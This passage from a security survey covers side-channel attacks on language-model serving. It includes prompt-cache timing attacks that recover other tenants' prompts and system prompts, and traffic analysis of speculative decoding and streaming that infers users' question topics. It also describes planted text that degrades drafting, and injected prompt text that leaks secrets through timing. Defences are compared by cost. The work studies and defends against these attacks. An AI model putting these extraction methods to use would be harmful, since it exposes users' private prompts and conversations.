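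The attacker also had a large collection of system prompts similar to the victim's. The full attack recovered 89% of tokens, using about 111 requests per token. If every token had an independent 89% chance of success, the attacker would recover about eight tokens on average before the first failure. In the test of 200 system prompts, the attacker recovered an average of 11.6 tokens per prompt from the half where the attack worked best. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, enough to reveal detailed instructions for a travel-planning assistant.

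Better guesses can considerably reduce the number of requests an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues used the serving-order signal on their own SGLang server and trained the attacker's model on text from the victim's field. In tests with a three-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of financial questions recovered within 1,000 requests from 2% to 90% and cut the average number of requests per token from 241 to 19. On two sets of medical questions, the share recovered rose from 37% to 55% and from 3% to 31%.

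These gains depend on the attacker knowing what the victim is likely to write about. When the researchers trained the attacker's model on financial text and the victim asked biomedical questions, the attack needed 54% more requests than with no training.

### When 16 tokens must match at once

Recovering text one token at a time works only if the attacker can detect a match of one more token. SGLang's cache made this possible in the tests above. With vLLM's default blocks of 16 tokens, a guess that gets 15 of them right looks the same as one that gets none right. Addagada calculates the number of possible blocks for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens:

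$$152{,}000^{16}\approx 10^{83}$$

No attacker could search that many. Addagada also found that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts one-token blocks, which would have allowed the easier search.

Even much smaller blocks make prompts harder to recover. When Song and colleagues repeated their system prompt attack with a minimum match of four tokens instead of one, the recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471.

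The figure of $10^{83}$ includes meaningless sequences of tokens, so it overstates the difficulty of guessing predictable text. If a language model could narrow each token to ten equally likely choices, $10^{16}$ sequences would remain. At 5,000 requests per minute, trying them all would take almost four million years. With only two choices per token, 65,536 sequences would remain, and the search would take about 13 minutes. Blocks of 16 tokens therefore protect ordinary prose well but give standard wording little protection.

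They also offer little protection to short fields in known templates. Addagada gives the example of a banking app that asks the model to show an account's transactions for a certain month. An attacker who knows the template needs to guess only the account number. An eight-digit number has $10^8$ possible values, but knowing the digits that identify a branch or card issuer can reduce this to between $10^4$ and $10^6$. Confirming a particular number still takes one request, whatever the block size.

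Providers keep cached prompts for between a few minutes and a few days, which limits how many values an attacker can try. At 5,000 requests per minute, trying $10^4$ values takes two minutes, $10^6$ takes a little over three hours, and $10^8$ takes two weeks. A full search of eight-digit numbers would therefore usually take too long, but a narrower search might not. These times assume that one timing measurement per guess is reliable. The attacker must also know all the text before the field and the rest of the block that contains it.

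Some providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. This protects short questions but not private text that follows long public instructions. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 public sets of instructions and tool descriptions for the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all of them exceeded 1,024 tokens. An attacker could copy these instructions to reach the minimum, then guess the user's text.

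### Do the attacks work on commercial services?

Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts from real services partly because, in preliminary tests, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement did not help, because the attacker's first request can put the guess into the cache, and a later hit may then come from that request rather than the victim's.

One wrong token also prevents all later matches, so an attacker who identifies each token correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of recovering 100 tokens in a row. At 89% accuracy, the chance is about one in 100,000.

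Gu and colleagues also reviewed Song and colleagues' system prompt attack. They noted that it ran locally without internet delays, relied on knowing what kinds of prompts victims send, cleared the cache between measurements and needed many measurements per token. They therefore judged such simulated attacks "currently unlikely to be real-world privacy threats". They did not rule out better attacks in future, and they expected known templates to be easier targets.

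Wang and colleagues disagree with the reassuring part of this assessment, arguing that earlier researchers underestimated the danger because they had not optimized the attacker's guesses. Their results weaken the objection about cost, at least for specialized services where users ask similar questions. The objection about noise still stands, because Wang and colleagues also tested their own server rather than a commercial service over the internet.

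Sun and colleagues avoided the noise in response times by using the cached-token counts that providers return with their answers. They ran the attack through a live routing service whose customers shared a provider's cache. One of their accounts sent a prompt ending in eight secret words, and another tried to recover them. The attacker knew the text before the secret and had four possible words for each position, which gave 65,536 combinations.

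The attacker identified all eight words correctly. About half of the experiment's 258 requests were a control run that repeated the attack without a victim. No candidate word stood out in that run, so the attacker's own cache entries could not explain the result. This answers Gu and colleagues' concern about contamination, but only for a small secret in a controlled test.

A larger search would be much harder. Sun and colleagues calculate that finding eight words chosen from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with the same checks. Two live runs with eight candidates per position stopped early because one request in each missed the cache. The service may have sent those requests to a different machine. The attack also needs exact token counts. In the researchers' test on 192 secret words, an attacker could identify all of them from exact counts, but only 16 or 17 from counts rounded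 down to multiples of eight.

The attacker must also share a cache with the victim. The large providers now say they separate their customers' caches, so the people most exposed are users of the same app, members of the same organization, customers of some routing services and users of privately run servers. A cache hit doesn't identify who sent the prompt, which Zheng and colleagues consider a serious limit on what an attacker could do with the stolen text. But Wu and colleagues point out that the text itself may name the user, as in a request to check the balance of a particular person's account. The sender is also easier to identify when few people share the cache. If only two colleagues share it, each would know that an unexpected hit came from the other's prompt.

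## Which defences stop cache timing leaks, and at what cost?

Giving each tenant separate cache keys stops one tenant from detecting another's cached prompts, but tenants can no longer reuse each other's computation, even for text that is the same for everyone. Researchers have proposed defences that keep more of the speed, though each leaves some cached text detectable. Some share only text that seems harmless, while others share everything but delay answers so that cache hits look like misses.

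### Separate keys for each tenant

vLLM looks up each cached block by a key, which is a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's key. For a prompt of three blocks, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, and a hash function $H$, the keys are:

$$h_1=H(T_1),\qquad h_2=H(h_1,T_2),\qquad h_3=H(h_2,T_3)$$

Two tenants who send the same prompt get the same three keys, so the second tenant's request finds the first tenant's stored blocks. A cache salt is a secret value $s$ that the engine mixes into the first key:

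$$h_1=H(s,T_1)$$

The other two formulas stay the same. If two tenants have different salts, their first keys differ. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the rest of their keys differ too. An attacker who guesses a victim's prompt exactly still gets a cache miss, because the engine looks up the prompt under the attacker's own keys.

Addagada proposes a defence called KVGov, which builds on this method. It computes each tenant's salt from the tenant's identity and a secret held by the server, so tenants cannot work out each other's salts. This added a negligible 1.3 microseconds per request.

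vLLM accepts a salt with each request, in an optional field called cache_salt. According to Pennas and Guarnieri (2026), in *PrefixWall*, its developers introduced the field after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a public vulnerability record for the timing leak. The record covers versions before 0.9.0 and has a severity score of 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low.

Even current versions of vLLM let users share cached prefixes unless the operator supplies salts. Sun and Xiao detected cache hits between accounts on version 0.26. SGLang also appears to share prefixes by default, since in *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) recovered other users' cached text from an SGLang server with no added defence. According to Sun and Xiao, the commercial provider Fireworks shared cached prompts globally in 2024 but now limits sharing and gives timing attacks as a reason.

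Requests reach the engine without the tenant's identity, so a component that can identify the tenant, such as the entry gateway, has to supply the salt. Users must not be able to choose their own, because anyone who knew another tenant's salt could share that tenant's cache. The salt also has to reach every layer that stores cached data. Sun and Xiao cite a study of a shared storage layer that left the salt out of its keys, which made cache hits detectable again.

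Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, a group whose members do not need protection from each other. When an app or routing service sends many people's requests through one account, its operator has to tell the provider which requests to separate.

Developers who cannot change the engine can get a similar effect by changing the prompt. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises them to put a unique session identifier early in the prompt, which changes the keys of all the text after it. The identifier needs to come early because text before it can still be reused. In a prompt with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, Addagada calculates that a difference at token 1,990 leaves about 124 reusable blocks, while a difference at token 5 leaves none. The identifier protects a user only if nobody else can send a prompt that contains it.

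### What separation costs

Giving each user a separate cache loses more reuse when different users' prompts have more text in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured cache reuse in three collections of prompts. In a collection of varied tasks, 63% of the cache could be reused between users and none within a single user's requests, so separate caches would eliminate all reuse. In multi-turn chats, 31% could be reused within users and 9% between them, so most reuse would remain.

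Separate caches for each tenant raised the time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. They also use more memory, because the server stores a copy of the same text for every tenant who sends it.

Much of this cost comes from text that is no secret, such as an app's standard instructions. Addagada proposes leaving a shared opening unsalted and adding the salt at the first block that may differ between tenants. If the first $k$ blocks are common to everyone, the next key becomes:

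$$h_{k+1}=H(s,h_k,T_{k+1})$$

All tenants can then reuse the first $k$ blocks, while every later block is private.

Addagada estimates the benefit for a prompt with a shared opening of 2,000 tokens and a private tail of 119. In the A100 measurements, a prompt of this total length took 149.6 ms uncached and 32.8 ms fully cached, a saving of 116.8 ms. With the new scheme, the server has to process only the private tail, which is 119 of the 2,119 tokens:

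$$32.8+\frac{119}{2119}\times149.6\approx41.2\ \text{ms}$$

The saving is then 108.4 ms, or about 93% of the original. With a shared opening of 1,500 tokens, it falls to about 63%.

These figures are estimates. Addagada did not measure the scheme, and vLLM's cache_salt cannot start partway through a prompt. The evidence for KVGov's protection also comes from simulation, with times fixed at 5 ms for a cache hit and 50 ms for a miss. KVGov reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0% in 1,000 simulated trials, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from the simulation's design. The argument for KVGov is that its hash function makes a match between two tenants' keys practically impossible.

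The same simulation gives better evidence on a simpler defence, clearing the cache at the end of each session. An attacker who acted during the session still succeeded in 19.5% of trials with a version of PROMPTPEEK and 9.8% with a version of Zheng and colleagues' attack.

Salting after a shared opening also leaves the opening detectable. This reveals little if every tenant uses the same text, but it may matter if only a few do. Someone has to decide where the private text begins, and placing the boundary too late exposes any private text before it.

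### Sharing only what seems harmless

Selective sharing is meant to automate that decision. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, marks every new cache block as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. The block then goes through up to three checks. Pattern rules search for items such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a small language model searches for less obvious personal information. If the small model's result is uncertain, the main model classifies the block using recent messages from the conversation. SafeKV shares the block with other users only after the block passes. The checks run in the background, so a slow one delays sharing but not the user's answer.

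Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV achieves up to 2.66 times the throughput of systems that isolate users' caches and reduces isolation's TTFT overhead by up to 40.58%.

If the checks miss sensitive text, SafeKV shares it like any other block, and an attacker can detect it. The pattern rules alone identified only 37% to 39% of test cases correctly, while the small model reached about 97%. On longer prompts where the context made the text sensitive, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a strong main model, raised accuracy above 90%, but the main model checks only cases where the small one is unsure, so it can't correct the small model's confident mistakes.

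SafeKV also monitors shared blocks and makes them private again if their use looks suspicious. To judge this, it divides the number of different users of a block by the number of hits. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two conflicting ways. In their design section, a block with little history counts as suspicious when this ratio is high, but in their security analysis it does when the ratio stays low. Under either rule, the safeguard responds only after hits have occurred, so it cannot prevent those hits from leaking information.

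Pennas and Guarnieri rebuilt SafeKV from its published description, because its code was not public, and tested it on four collections of real prompts. Their version failed to protect about 3% of the prompts, including "john dot smith at protonmail dot com" and "I work in the only bakery in the city". A detector built around personal data may also miss a confidential contract or product plan that names nobody.

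*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as PROMPTPEEK, proposes a finer-grained defence. It uses a privacy detector to mark individual sensitive tokens and shares the text around them. In a collection of prompts with retrieved web passages, the user's own text made up 8.8% of the average prompt, but the detector marked only 0.2% of the whole prompt as sensitive. An ordinary prefix cache still could not share anything after the first private word.

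CachePrune avoids this by reusing stretches of text wherever they appear in a prompt. Stored keys and values depend on the preceding words, so they are not exactly right in a new prompt. CachePrune therefore selects stretches that depend little on their surroundings and recomputes the keys and values of the tokens that depend on them most. Wu and colleagues report a negligible effect on answer quality and a TTFT up to 4.5 times lower than without sharing. The cache hit rate was 44% higher than with existing reuse methods, but they made that comparison with the privacy filter off.

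If the detector misses a sensitive token, an attacker can detect it directly. Even with perfect detection, the shared text may give clues to the private words. When Wu and colleagues tested this, an attacker recovered 2.2% of the hidden details exactly and the meaning of 6.4%.

Sharing public documents can also reveal private information, because the choice of document depends on the user's question. Sun and Xiao demonstrated this on an ordinary shared cache, with a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages to answer a victim's questions. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first, with 85% to 97% accuracy compared with 25% by chance. A detector that correctly classified all of those passages as public would not stop this leak.

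### Judging text by who reuses it

PrefixWall, which Pennas and Guarnieri have since renamed CacheSolidarity, records who created each cache entry and watches for reuse by someone else. It does not examine the meaning of prompts.

Suppose Alice and Bob send the same template with different names in it. Bob's request reuses the cached entries for the template, and PrefixWall flags the last entry the two requests share. When Carol sends the template with a guess at Alice's name, she can reuse the entries up to the flag, but the server recomputes everything after it, so her request takes the same time whether her guess is right or wrong. Alice can still reuse her own entries beyond the flag.

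Pennas and Guarnieri report that PrefixWall achieves up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating users. Its checks took 0.007 ms per request. Across their test workloads, performance stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. The gap comes from harmless text that PrefixWall stops sharing because several people have used it.

PrefixWall does not protect a secret in the first cache entry, because no earlier entry exists to carry a flag. It also cannot stop an attacker who is the first other person to reuse a prefix and who guesses the next part correctly. In four prompt collections, 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first entry, and an attacker could recover an average of 3.24% on the first attempt.

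That average understates the risk from someone who only wants to confirm a known document or account number, because PrefixWall does not stop a correct first guess. Pennas and Guarnieri themselves recommend full isolation where absolute security is needed.

### Making hits look like misses

A provider could instead share the whole cache but delay each cached answer to take as long as an uncached one. Gu and colleagues suggested this and noted that the provider would still save GPU time. Users would lose the speed benefit, so Mirage is designed to delay answers only during an attack.

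To recover unknown text, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same prefix, so Mirage counts the new continuations each user sends under a sensitive prefix. By default, the first one passes at full speed. If the user soon sends another, the gateway starts delaying answers under that prefix so that cache hits and nearly all misses appear to take the same time. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst that reveals the delay. The GPU can process other requests during the delay.

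On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median time to first token for a sensitive prompt was 150 ms in normal use and 418 ms under attack. Delaying every sensitive request would have imposed about 417 ms on ordinary users too. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mirage cut the success rate of an attack based on Song and colleagues' method from 92.4% to 0.2%, and that of an attack based on Wang and colleagues' method from 68.8% to zero.

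Separate caches for each tenant also kept attack success at or below 1% in these tests, but they reduced serving capacity more than Mirage did. At 24 requests per second, the Llama server handled about 1.6 times as much traffic with Mirage as with separate caches.

Mirage by default does not delay the first continuation, so an attacker gets one guess, which may be enough to confirm a known text. It also keeps separate counts for each logged-in user, so the protection depends on limiting how many accounts one person can open. The counts fade over time, which helps an attacker who spreads out their guesses. Yan and Zhang expect the server to discard the victim's cache entry before such an attacker can finish, but some commercial providers now keep entries for up to 24 hours.

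### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao raise a more basic objection to this kind of defence, which is that delaying the answer after a cache hit does not change how much GPU time the hit frees. Every request queued behind the hit still finishes earlier, each by the full time saved. An attacker with requests in that queue can detect the hit from when those requests finish, without looking at the delayed answer.

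The study measured the leak as an "advantage", the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of the same answer when it is not. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The study ran vLLM on one GPU and replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud at up to half the server's capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test gave an advantage of at least 0.98.

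At a quarter and half of capacity, the response time of a cache hit was almost useless to an attacker for a text of 1,024 tokens, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. A defence could therefore look successful if its designers measured only that response. Sun and Xiao simulated a perfect defence of this kind, which made the hit's own response time identical to that of a miss, and the attacker still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

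This result also weakens the case for letting PrefixWall switch off its protection when the server is busy and hits take about as long as misses, because requests queued behind a hit may still reveal it. With the protection always on, Sun and Xiao detected the first hit between tenants with an advantage of about 0.98. They could also detect PrefixWall's flags, because a flag changes how much of a later request the server recomputes.

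Random delays have to be much longer than the timing shift they are meant to hide. Noise of 20 ms, the amount Addagada simulated, left the attacker's advantage above 0.98 under load. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the shift.

Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit, which applies however a provider uses its customers' identities. If a tenant's response times do not depend at all on what other tenants have cached, then the tenant cannot be getting faster answers from their text. If the provider accepts a small leak, the benefit can only be correspondingly small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage that the provider allows, $k$ the number of other accounts that have sent a text, and $R$ the range within which response times can vary. Then:

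$$\text{average time saved}\le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

For example, if response times vary by at most one second, ten other accounts have sent the text, and the allowed advantage is 0.001, sharing can save a tenant at most 10 ms on average. The limit is much higher for text that thousands of accounts use, such as a popular template, and lowest for text that only one other account has sent, which is also the text most likely to be private.

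A provider can in principle hide cache hits completely by releasing each answer when it would have arrived if tenants did not share a cache. Tenants then get no faster answers from sharing, and the provider saves only GPU time. The provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin, which can cancel that saving. In Sun and Xiao's illustration of a fully busy server, the margins used up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

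Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, which appeared in the same month, but their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage gets its higher throughput by letting the GPU move straight on to other requests, and it does not delay requests outside the protected prefix. Yan and Zhang's guarantee covers answers under that prefix but not the effect on the rest of the queue. Until someone tests this, attackers' near-zero success rates against Mirage apply only to the attacks its designers tried.

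Sun and Xiao's attack also has limits. It shows whether a known text is in the cache but does not reconstruct an unknown prompt. They tested it only on their own servers, not on a commercial service. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already discarded the victim's text. With four servers and a router that ignored cache contents, a single test of a 1,024-token text had an advantage of 0.11 or less, because it usually reached the wrong server. Honest users lose cache hits for the same reason.

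### Why a salt cannot protect a semantic cache

A salt works only if the cache requires exact matches. A semantic cache matches by similarity, and Addagada points out that different salts do not make two tenants' questions any less similar. The operator has to give each tenant a separate index, so that a search never includes another tenant's questions. Addagada did not test this, and tenants would again be unable to reuse each other's entries.

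Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to a semantic cache. Their version detects a rapid series of questions about different people or topics, then delays the fast answers. In tests on 40 medical topics, an attacker could tell which of ten topics someone had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials without the defence and 4% to 13% with it, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A semantic hit frees even more GPU time than a prefix hit, so Sun and Xiao's objection may apply here too, although they did not study semantic caches.

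### Costs and remaining gaps

| Defence | What it removes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt for each tenant | Prefix-cache hits between tenants | All reuse between tenants | Users who share a salt; semantic caches |
| Salt after a shared opening | Hits between tenants on later text | About 7% of the saving in Addagada's estimate | Use of the opening; a misplaced boundary |
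| SafeKV | Hits on text judged sensitive | Background checks and delayed sharing | Missed secrets; all text judged harmless |
| CachePrune | Hits on tokens marked sensitive | Detection and some recomputation | Missed tokens; clues in the shared text |
| PrefixWall | Most repeated guessing | Some reuse of harmless text | Secrets in the first entry; a correct first guess; detectable flags |
| Mirage | Timing differences in delayed answers | Slower answers under a suspected attack | The first guess; probably the effect on queued requests |

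## What does speculative decoding reveal to a network observer?

With speculative decoding, a server produces more tokens at a time when the text is predictable, and someone watching a user's network traffic can see this pattern in the size and timing of encrypted packets. Researchers have used the pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user asked. Streaming also exposes the length of each piece of text, with or without speculative decoding, and on some commercial services these lengths account for nearly all of the measured leak. Separate caches stop tenants from detecting each other's prompts, but they do not protect users from someone watching their network traffic.

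### How drafting and acceptance work

In each step, the drafter, which uses less compute than the main model, proposes the next $g$ tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. When the main model rejects a token, the server also discards the drafted tokens after it, because the drafter based them on the rejected token.

Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, set out the usual rule for a model that picks its words at random. If the drafter gave a token probability $q$ and the main model gives it probability $p$, the server accepts the token with probability

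$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

For example, if the drafter gives the word "river" a probability of 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.4, the server accepts the word 80% of the time. After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the drafter did. This correction leaves the output distribution unchanged. If the server always uses the main model's most likely token, it accepts a drafted token only when the two match.

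The main model's pass also supplies one token of its own, which is either the replacement for a rejected draft or, if all the drafts pass, the token that follows them. A step therefore produces between 1 and $g+1$ tokens. Suppose that each draft has the same probability $a$ of acceptance once the drafts before it have passed. The first $i$ drafts all pass with probability $a^i$, so the expected number of tokens per step is

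$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^g=\frac{1-a^{g+1}}{1-a}$$

With four drafted tokens, this gives:

$$a=0.8:\ \frac{1-0.8^5}{0.2}\approx3.4\qquad\qquad a=0.5:\ \frac{1-0.5^5}{0.5}\approx1.9$$

Individual steps differ even more than the averages. At $a=0.8$, 41% of steps produce the maximum of five tokens and 20% produce only one, compared with 6% and 50% at $a=0.5$.

In real text, $a$ varies from word to word. It is high in stock phrases, lists and repeated terms, which the drafter guesses well, and low where the text is unexpected. The sequence of group sizes in an answer therefore depends on the answer's wording, and so indirectly on the question.

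An attacker can also try to lower $a$. Jones and colleagues showed that text planted in a document can make the main model reject more drafts, which slows the service and raises its costs but leaks nothing. Across seven drafting methods, one of their attacks cut the average speedup by 12.2% to 36.8%, depending on the task.

### Why encryption does not hide the pattern

Web services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, modern TLS adds only a fixed amount to the size of each message:

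$$\text{encrypted size}=\text{original size}+\text{a constant}$$

If a server sends all the tokens from one step in a single packet, more tokens make a larger packet. If it sends each token separately, several tokens from one step appear as a burst of packets followed by a pause. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns at DeepSeek, whose website sent bursts of single-token packets and whose API sent packets that mostly held one to three tokens.

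The traffic reveals both how many tokens arrive together and how many characters each packet holds. The token count varies with the text because of speculative decoding or a similar method, while the character count varies whenever a service streams its answers. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier attack reconstructed about 27% of model outputs from the lengths of individual tokens.

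This observer must be on the victim's network path but, unlike someone who exploits cache timing, does not need to share a cache with the victim. In all of these studies, the attacker first sent many requests to the same service to learn what its traffic looks like for different questions.

### The first results, from timing

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) was the first paper to show that such optimizations leak information. Carlini and Nasr reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April, and published the paper in October.

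Carlini and Nasr first checked whether commercial models answered easy requests faster than hard ones. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to produce 100 tokens when asked to count to 100 as when asked to write a program. The later preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo were 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. They could not tell which technique OpenAI had introduced, but speculative decoding would have this effect.

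Researchers tested five public methods for generating predictable text faster, including speculative decoding, on their own server. After about ten messages, they could tell from packet timing whether a simulated user was asking for medical advice or coding help in 89.5% to 99.8% of conversations.

Carlini and Nasr's tests on commercial APIs were narrower. The victim asked for 50 numbers, either in order or at random, and the attacker had to determine which. Accuracy was 94.7% for GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tested. For Claude 3 Opus, it was only 60% at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. It rose to 100% when they used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held.

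On the ChatGPT website, the attacker could tell medical from programming questions using the traffic from a single answer, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. About half the time, the attacker also identified which of ten languages the model was writing in, compared with 10% by chance. These tests used packet sizes as well as timing, so they do not show how much of the leak came from faster decoding.

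The timing patterns did not always last. Over a month, attacks on the Claude models kept working, those on GPT-4 slowly lost accuracy, and those on GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An attacker would have to keep collecting new reference data.

Carlini and Nasr also considered a stronger attacker, who can add text to the victim's prompt but cannot read the answer. This attacker can add a question about a secret in the prompt, chosen so that the main model answers it correctly and the drafter does not. Whether the server accepts the draft then depends on the secret, and the attacker can tell whether it did from the delay before the second token. On open models, the best question produced the intended timing difference 97% to 99% of the time. The secrets in this test were numbers from 1 to 1,000, which are much easier to search than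 real card or phone numbers.

### Identifying a medical question from packet sizes

Wei and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied speculative decoding using packet sizes, because network and server delays make timing noisy. They imagined a medical chatbot whose users ask one of 50 known questions, such as what causes shingles or who is most at risk of a heart attack. The attacker sent each question to the chatbot up to 30 times and trained a classifier on the resulting traffic. The classifier then had to identify which of the same 50 questions a victim asked.

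They tested four drafting methods. Three ran on local machines. The fourth, EAGLE, ran in vLLM on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Accuracy depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words:

| Method | Where the drafts come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A datastore of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
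| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Token sequences the model generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. At higher temperatures, the same question produces more varied answers, so its traffic is harder to recognise. REST is an exception because its drafts come from stored conversations, which keeps its traffic patterns very stable.

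These figures reflect both the number of tokens in each packet and the length of their text. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, so packet sizes showed only how many tokens each packet held. At temperature 0.3, the attack still identified 40% to 50% of questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD. At temperature 1.0, it identified about 20% with LADE and 30% with BiLD. A provider that hides only the length of each token therefore still leaks much of this information.

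Packet arrival times were a much weaker signal. On the remote EAGLE server at temperature 0.3, they were enough to identify 14.4% of questions, and 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. These results are consistent with Carlini and Nasr's high scores, because picking one question out of 50 is much harder than choosing between two.

The attack was also much less accurate when the attacker did not know the exact questions. When the victim asked a reworded version, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the attacker trained only on a separate list of common diseases, and a guess counted as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the real one. The attack succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guesses. A real user could also ask about something outside the list, which these tests did not allow.

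### What a drafting datastore can leak

REST creates a separate risk, from users of the service rather than network observers. It searches a datastore for text that matches the end of the current answer and proposes the text that follows as a draft. If several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the accepted drafts among them came from the datastore, which a company might have filled with private documents or past conversations to make the drafts more accurate.

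Wei and colleagues tested this with a store of 120,000 public chatbot conversations. A user who asked for random paragraphs extracted about 70,000 different sequences in three hours. Requests that built on text already extracted raised this to about 200,000, at more than 25 tokens per second. Padding does not help, because the attacker is the intended recipient of the answer. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping private data out of the store or anonymizing it.

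### What streaming leaks without speculative decoding

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could detect a conversation about a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, among many others from the packets of a streamed answer. They did not target any particular optimization. They sent 100 versions of a question on that topic and 11,716 unrelated questions to 28 commercial models, and tested their classifiers on wordings that had not appeared in training.

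Each classifier's score is its average precision, the measure Gu and colleagues used in their cache audit. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For most of the 17, packet sizes alone were enough to reach that level. With Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100% and timing alone at most 64.3%. Timing mattered more for services that sent many tokens per message. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged nearly 18, timing alone gave 83.4% and sizes alone 78.5%.

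The topic would be rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That projection is uncertain because the test data contained too few unrelated questions to measure such low error rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 10,000, the observer would get five false alarms for every correct detection at that detection rate. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these figures, though they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

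More recent work suggests that broad categories of request leak as well. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) streamed answers from ten open models and tried to tell apart six kinds of request, such as summaries, code and mathematics. Their classifier used only the traffic from the model to the user and was right 67.4% of the time on prompts it had not seen, compared with 16.7% by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the answers and how long the models took to generate them. Their explanation does not involve speculative decoding. The benchmark has only 60 different prompts, so it is weak evidence about real conversations, which are more varied.

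Zhang and colleagues measured the two kinds of information separately on several services. Their classifier assigned each conversation to one of ten medical or ten legal topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical, group sizes only | Medical, with text lengths | Legal, group sizes only | Legal, with text lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
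| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| Chat app on vLLM with speculative decoding | 77.7% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| Chat app built on a GPT model | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |

DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction, a relative of speculative decoding in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead. Group sizes alone identified the topic more than half the time on both DeepSeek and vLLM. They were useless on GPT-4o because nearly all of the API's packets held two tokens regardless of the text. The entire leak from GPT-4o came from text lengths, so turning off speculative decoding would not have stopped it.

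Zhang and colleagues then reconstructed whole conversations, using a language model to write text that fitted both the topic and the observed lengths. They report an average success rate of 95%, but they counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts followed a fixed form, and the attacker's closest example already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning before reconstruction. The results for answers to legal questions are more convincing. On the DeepSeek website, character-level similarity rose from 0.42 for the closest examples to 0.90 for the reconstruction. On the GPT-4o API, which showed only the combined length of each pair of tokens, the reconstruction's similarity reached just 0.49.

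### What the defences cost

A provider can make packets the same size, add random filler, send tokens in larger groups, or release them at a fixed rate. The table shows how several of these defences performed against Wei and colleagues' attack on 50 medical questions, at temperature 0.8, and against McDonald and Bar Or's attack on GPT-4o mini. The figures for the first attack are accuracies and those for the second are average precision, so the two sets can't be compared.

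| Defence | Attack | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad each packet's text to 1,024 bytes | Medical questions | 49% to 100% | 2% to 3% | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | Medical questions, LADE | 65.6% | 3.6% | 5 times as many bytes of text |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | Medical questions, REST | 100% | 27.2% | 8 times as many bytes of text |
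| Send 20 steps together | Medical questions, LADE | 65% | 9.2% | Less frequent updates |
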